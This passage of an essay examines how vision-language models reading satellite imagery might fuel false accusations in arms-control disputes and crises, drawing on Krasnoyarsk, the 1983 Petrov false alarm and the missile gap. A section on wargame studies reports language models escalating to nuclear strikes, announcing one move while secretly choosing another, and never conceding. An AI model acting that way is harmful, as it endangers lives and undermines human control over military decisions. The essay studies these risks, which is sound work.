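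Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites and spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to a group of American scientists that his country "unswervingly observes the spirit and letter" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Urge U.S. to Affirm ABM Treaty*. Soviet officials also complained about new American radars in Texas and Georgia, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. This complaint was weak because both radars stood on the edge of the United States. An internal Soviet paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, raised a stronger complaint about another American radar at Thule, in Greenland, which is not American territory.

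Some Soviet officials knew the main American charge was correct. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged the violation in an internal memo in December 1986, but the public denials continued. The National Security Archive has published the memo.

By 1988 the radar was holding up other agreements. At talks in Geneva that year, American officials said new arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviet Union destroyed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, Colin Powell told President Reagan that his advisers were split on whether to declare a "material breach", which could have justified abandoning the treaty. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, offered to turn the site into an international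 space centre. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he also offered to dismantle the radar if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for an agreed period.

In 1989 Shevardnadze conceded that the radar was "an open violation". He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. By then the United States had spent six years pressing a charge that was correct from the start about a building that nobody could hide or move.

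Faster image analysis could have found the radar sooner but would hardly have shortened the dispute, which was about what the radar was for. The Americans were only partly right about its purpose. Pentagon officials considered it a key part of a forbidden nationwide missile defence, but it now seems more likely that the Soviet Union wanted to close a gap in its early-warning coverage. The designers had proposed two sites that the treaty allowed, but the Defence Ministry chose the inland site instead to save money.

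The episode counts strongly against the fourth premise in treaty disputes. If the American charge had been false, six years would have been enough to discover the mistake, perhaps through a visit like the one that cleared Kumchang-ri. Iraq is the main exception, because time to check does not help if leaders have already decided to act. The United States invaded in early 2003, before UN inspectors had finished their work there.

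The fifth premise holds fairly well in these disputes, because governments often respond to an accusation or a suspension with one of their own, as Russia and the United States did over New START in 2023. A false accusation is therefore more likely to end a treaty than to start a war.

### Crises and the false alarm of September 1983

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile, followed by four more. Oko's satellites detected launches by the heat of rocket exhaust. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached a satellite at an angle that caused the system to register it as launches.

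Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide whether to report the warning to his superiors as an attack. He judged it a false alarm and waited for confirmation from other sensors, which never came. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles.

The timing was bad because Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018). An agency with that objective will tend to find such preparations even when there are none, just as a VLM will tend to find a launcher when a user asks where the launcher is, even if the image doesn't contain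 one.

Petrov's decision is evidence against the second premise, since he reviewed the false reading and rejected it. The evidence is modest, because another officer might have passed the warning on. Even then, Soviet leaders might have waited, but not for long. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and ground radars can detect it only around halfway through the flight, so the leaders would have had about 15 minutes to decide after the radars should have detected something.

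None of the proposals described earlier would put a VLM in a missile warning system. A VLM is more likely to matter in a slower crisis, when analysts have hours to check its output. Suppose a VLM reports that 12 mobile launchers have left their base, and the next radar satellite will pass in three hours. An analyst can find the error in minutes if the launchers are still visible in the image. But if they have left, even the next pass may not show why. Analysts would therefore have time to catch most hallucinations, but often not enough to correct a mistake about intent.

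People under pressure have attacked before checking, as with the Korean airliner, the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, and the school at Minab. These cases give the fourth premise considerable support for conventional weapons in a crisis. No government has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, but there have been too few alarms to show that the risk is small.

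The fifth premise has less support. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China suspended military talks with the United States and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but China did not strike back. Iran did not openly retaliate for the downing of its airliner and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. In October 1962 a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 without Moscow's approval, and President Kennedy decided against bombing the missile site responsible.

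These cases are only partly reassuring, because China and Iran were much weaker than the United States and none of the three attacks threatened a country's nuclear forces. A government that believed it was about to lose its missiles might behave differently.

### Wargames with language models

Governments could also ask language models what to do about a reading. Researchers have used written descriptions of events to test how models behave in simulated crises. The models did not read images, so the results are not evidence about false readings. They are relevant to the fourth and fifth premises, but only if leaders let a model decide or rely heavily on its advice.

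In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model lead eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose among 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

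No model significantly reduced the level of conflict over the two weeks, and all built up their armed forces. In the scenario that began without an attack, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged about 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation, or 0.21 percent of its actions. GPT-4-Base, a version without training to follow instructions or behave safely, averaged about 20, and its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

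Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They gave some countries conflicting goals, and the models they tested are now very old. The study's most lasting result may be how much the models differed, since an agency could not assume that a replacement model would be as cautious as the one before it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached a given level.

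| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 comes from two games, and in both the model had chosen a less aggressive action. Payne's software occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or a misunderstood order. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the rival saw what looked like a deliberate attack, much as a government would if it believed a false reading. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

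The results give some support to the fifth premise. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models also had eight options for making concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never chose any of them and at most reduced the violence.

One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Still, testing a model on a slow treaty dispute could be a poor guide to the advice it would give in a crisis.

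Human leaders would probably be more careful than the models. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His game also ended with a winner and a loser, which may have discouraged compromise. Real leaders can accept a draw, and they have to live with the consequences of a nuclear strike.

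If the same model reads an image and recommends a response, an official may hear the recommendation before anyone has questioned the reading. Separating the two tasks would give a reviewer a chance to catch a wrong reading before it leads to a recommendation.

### The missile gap

Satellite images have also calmed leaders. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies feared that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and their flights over it ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. Analysts filled the gaps with estimates of what Soviet factories could build.

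Corona, the first American series of photographic spy satellites, first returned film from orbit in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September they had cut the estimate to 10 to 25, largely because new Corona images showed so few bases. The "missile gap" favoured the United States.

A model with a fairly high error rate could have reached the same conclusion. If it found 90 percent of launchers, a force of 100 would produce about 90 detections, far more than 25. But an accusation about one hidden launcher may depend on a single reading. Machine analysis is therefore safer for estimating the size of a force than for proving a small violation, if the satellites cover the whole country and the model recognises every kind of base.

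Information that reassures one side can alarm the other. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that American nuclear forces were stronger than Soviet ones. This exposed Nikita Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet strength, and some historians think it encouraged him to put missiles in Cuba the following year. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so better information did not end the arms race.

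### Images that demand a public answer

President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap but would not reveal the secret photographs that supported him, and Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. Today a president could cite commercial images, but so could anyone else. A vision-language model (VLM) would let many more people search those images and publish an alarming claim within hours.

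Leaders would then have to respond before their own analysts had finished. An accusation made on television is harder to withdraw than a suspicion raised in private, which a government can quietly drop, as the United States and the Soviet Union did several times in the 1970s. If the accusation is false, the accused government may also have to choose between an embarrassing silence and revealing secret information to disprove it.

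Publicity began to affect the Krasnoyarsk dispute within weeks. On 5 August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) described what the satellite had found and criticised the Reagan administration for its silence. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly gave outsiders evidence independent of Washington by publishing a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

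But public pressure did not make Reagan act rashly. Five years after the discovery of the radar, members of Congress were writing to him about it, and his advisers were still debating what to call the violation. Press reports about Kumchang-ri led to threats against the Agreed Framework and then to an inspection. In both cases, publicity made an accusation more likely but did not lead to an attack. A claim about an imminent launch would be more dangerous because leaders could not wait even a day to respond.

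### What the United States and China have said about human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader understanding. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first wording would cover a strike on a single truck, but the second might not.

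China's account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Human control would prevent a model from launching an attack by itself, a safeguard worth having given the wargame results. It would do less about the five premises, which can all hold even with people in charge at every step. A president who ordered a strike because of a false reading would still have kept the promise of human control. To address that danger, the two governments would also have to promise to check the evidence, for example by having a person examine the original image and look for confirmation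 from a second sensor.

They have also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could weaken the fourth premise if officials used it to ask about a worrying reading before acting. It is unclear whether such a reading would count as an AI incident, and asking would reveal what the satellites had detected. The answer might also be false, as the Soviet answers about Krasnoyarsk were. Even so, waiting for it would delay action, and a few hours may be enough for another satellite to pass over the site.
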